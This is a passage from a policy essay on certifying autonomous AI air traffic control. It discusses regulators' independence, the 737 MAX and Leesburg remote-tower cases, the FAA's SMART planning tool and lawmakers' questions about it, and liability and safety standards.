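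Repeated submissions create another problem. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing the regulator's test, and the developer submits twenty such versions, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The regulator needs to know how many versions failed before the one submitted for approval, and must keep some exercises unused for testing later versions.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices, which lets a manufacturer agree certain future changes to an AI model in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. An aviation authority could do the same for a learned controller whose every instruction passes through an AL 1 monitor. The provider would still have to show that the monitor catches the new version's mistakes as reliably as it caught the old version's.

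Security updates can't always wait for a full review, because attackers may already be exploiting the weakness being fixed. The file should describe an emergency procedure, such as installing the update in one quiet sector first and keeping the previous version ready. The procedure should also allow the regulator to reduce traffic or close the service if neither version is safe to run.

### Who should judge the file?

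Within the FAA, the organisation that runs air traffic control and the office that oversees it report to the same administrator, who also answers for flight delays. The European Union requires national supervisory authorities to be independent of the providers they oversee, and in the United Kingdom the Civil Aviation Authority regulates NATS.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, examined how well the American arrangement had worked before the January 2025 collision in Washington. In January 2026 it concluded that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. It also listed the FAA's failure to fully follow its own safety management system as a contributing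 factor.

The FAA had data showing that an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, about two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. A regulator should therefore be wary of a monitoring plan that collects warnings without requiring anyone to act on them.

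The collision also led Congress to consider changes. One version of a House bill, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), includes sections on a safety risk assessment tool and on a task force to improve controllers' conflict alerts. Robert Poole of the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours private provision of public services, has long argued for a larger change, with a separate organisation running air traffic control and the FAA only regulating it. Canada separated the two roles in 1996.

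A regulator that is separate from the air traffic service can refuse approval more easily, but it may still miss a problem. Switzerland's air traffic service had a separate regulator, yet it let one controller work alone at night before the Überlingen collision. For an autonomous system, the FAA could add an outside assessor with the right to publish its findings. A European authority might need one too if the provider and its supplier employed most of the people who understood the system.

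### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows the risk of letting an applicant decide how severe a hazard is. Its MCAS function could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. The rule that no single failure may cause a hazard applies only to catastrophic hazards, so this classification made it easier to accept a single sensor.

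During development, Boeing changed MCAS to let it move the horizontal tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and to let it operate at lower speeds. The classification for normal flight remained "major". The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor could set off. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two aircraft, and 346 people died in the crashes.

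The FAA had let Boeing's own employees approve much of the design on its behalf, which US law allows. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the share of certification plans delegated to Boeing grew from about a third early in the project to almost nine-tenths by November 2016. FAA engineers did not know the full extent of the changes to MCAS. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to review assumptions about human reactions before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

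A provider of autonomous control could make a similar mistake by rating a wrong clearance as "hazardous" on the assumption that TCAS and the pilots would prevent the collision. The regulator should decide that classification itself and reconsider it whenever the system gains authority, for instance when a provider wants to raise the limit from twelve aircraft to twenty.

### The remote tower at Leesburg

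Years of successful operation did not lead to approval for the remote control tower at Leesburg, Virginia. The Swedish company Saab installed cameras at the town's small airport so that controllers could direct traffic from a room without a view of the runway. Tests began in 2015, and controllers used the system for regular service from 2018. In 2021 the FAA judged it operationally viable, meaning that controllers could use it to provide the service.

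The FAA still had to approve the system's design, which required evidence about its requirements, software and testing. The approval process evolved during the trial and came to include tests at the agency's technical centre in New Jersey. In early 2023 Saab decided to stop seeking approval, and the FAA ended remote operations that June because it would not let an unapproved system run indefinitely. Controllers moved to a temporary tower at the airport.

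Supporters of the project complained that the FAA had changed its requirements partway through, and they had some reason to, since controllers in Sweden had been using Saab's equipment to direct traffic remotely since 2015. But the FAA was right that years of good service with controllers watching the screens could not replace evidence about the design. An autonomous controller would need much more of that evidence, so before the first live trial, its developer should agree with the regulator on what evidence to submit.

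### The FAA's new AI tool

The FAA's AI tool raises some of the same questions, although it does not control aircraft. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a cloud-based planning system that predicts congestion and helps the agency and airlines agree on routes and departure times. Air Space Intelligence is developing it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argues that small early adjustments can prevent bottlenecks, but OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that sceptics doubt whether technology built for airline dispatchers can work for the whole country.

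*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes a process in which FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. This would be about Level 1 on EASA's scale.

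SMART went into use around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026, at the start of a planned 90-day evaluation. Fifty days later, on 10 November, the FAA extended it to all 22 of its en-route centres. According to FAA figures that Ryan cites, SMART had by then contributed to 180 reroutes, which saved an average of about 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures measure efficiency. Even if all 180 reroutes were harmless, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in 60 causes a problem.

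The FAA's safety assessment is harder to judge from outside. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen lawmakers asked the agency to pause SMART. They wanted to know whether the FAA had formally decided to put the tool into service, completed its usual safety risk document or skipped any steps to meet the launch date. They also asked how the tool performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and who oversees it independently. They had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all.

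Most Democrats on the House transportation committee separately asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They were concerned that SMART could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). Public anxiety about AI was also rising when the company's chief executive explained the tool to NPR (Rose, 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*).

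The lawmakers' questions about testing and training remained unanswered after the November announcement. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They had still received no substantive proof of validation. They raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout, and asked for a reply by 30 November. They also mentioned a nationwide ground stop three days after the expansion, but the FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor.

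The FAA may have done work that it has not released, so none of this proves that its assessment was poor. A planning tool also needs much less evidence than an autonomous controller. But a regulator would need good answers to all these basic questions about tests, degraded data and independent oversight before letting a machine issue clearances.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has ruled out that step for the United States. "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America," he said at the launch. A later secretary could change this policy, but for now an American applicant would be refused on political grounds before any technical review.

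### Controllers, pilots and advocates of automation

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the American controllers' union, has accepted SMART as a planning tool. Its president, Nick Daniels, distinguishes planning from separating aircraft, and says people will continue to do the separating. The international federation of controllers' associations, IFATCA, supports automation that assists controllers, but its policy requires controllers to remain the key element of the system and keep overall control of it. EASA's level 3B is incompatible with that policy.

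A regulator should ask controllers for cases that the system may handle badly, and have the developer test each one, because controllers know which parts of the work never appear in a specification. Controllers also have jobs to protect, so their general objection to a system without controllers deserves less weight than a specific case the system fails.

Pilots' unions have had a similar dispute over their own jobs. The Air Line Pilots Association in America and the European Cockpit Association oppose airliners with only one pilot at the controls during cruise. In 2025 a study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two. The regulator put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a person, and would probably do the same for air traffic control. Pilots also have a direct interest in autonomous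 air traffic control, because they would have to decide within seconds whether to obey an unusual instruction from a machine.

The strongest argument for automation is capacity. NASA's Heinz Erzberger argued that controllers' workload limits how many aircraft a sector can take. Automation could also help where controllers are scarce or tired. But two of the three vendors then in the SMART project said it would not replace controllers' second-by-second decisions, according to E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*.

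### Who is responsible when no person gave the clearance?

After an accident today, investigators can usually identify the controller who gave an instruction, but others may also be responsible. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the national air traffic service of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision.

Existing law does not clearly cover a clearance that no person gave. In the United States, victims can sue the government for the negligence of its employees, including controllers. They generally cannot sue it for the negligence of independent contractors or for decisions that involve policy judgement. Without a controller, their case would concern how a contractor designed the system and why the FAA approved it, and the government could argue that both are excluded. Congress could prevent this by making the government liable for the system's instructions as if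 an employee had given them.

The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim would have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Proving a defect in a learned model could still be difficult, since even a model that meets its approved error rate will sometimes be wrong. The directive eases the burden of proof in some technically complex cases.

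The regulator could settle part of the liability question in advance by requiring the provider to accept responsibility to passengers and airlines for every clearance, and to recover costs from its suppliers afterwards. The system would also have to record its inputs, software version and rejected options so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. If a controller is on call, as at Level 3A, the file should state when responsibility passes to that person. IFATCA's policy is that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check. The same protection should cover a controller who receives an alarm 20 seconds before a collision.

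### Level A, or safer than today's controllers?

The argument for accepting any system that is safer than people is much weaker for air traffic control than for cars. Some advocates of automation make this argument because people would die during the wait for a better system. It is persuasive for cars, because about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. At EUROCONTROL's limit, air traffic management would directly cause about one accident in Europe every four years. Delaying a system that halved that rate by ten years would lead to about one extra accident, while approving one that turned out to be ten times worse than the limit would lead to about two in its first year.

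The comparison also depends on which controllers the regulator chooses. A rested controller in light traffic is a much harder standard to beat than one working alone at night with equipment out of service. The fair comparison is with the service that would otherwise handle the same traffic, including its staff shortages. A provider that plans to increase traffic should also count accidents per year, because doubling the number of flights at the same risk per flight would double the number of accidents.

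Level A certification concerns how rigorously people developed and checked the software, not whether it keeps aircraft safer than human controllers do. A program could meet every Level A objective and still handle storms worse than a person, and a learned controller could outperform people for years despite a dangerous fault that nobody had found. European rules already require evidence of both rigorous development and safe operation, since the service must normally be at least as safe after a change and its software must meet the assurance level for its hazards. EASA also insists that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations.

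A regulator should therefore require AL 1 for every function whose errors nothing else would reliably catch. It should also require a comparison of the whole operation with the existing service. The comparison should cover the worst cases separately from the average. Otherwise, a system could pass by preventing many small losses of separation while adding a rare failure that leaves twenty aircraft without air traffic control.
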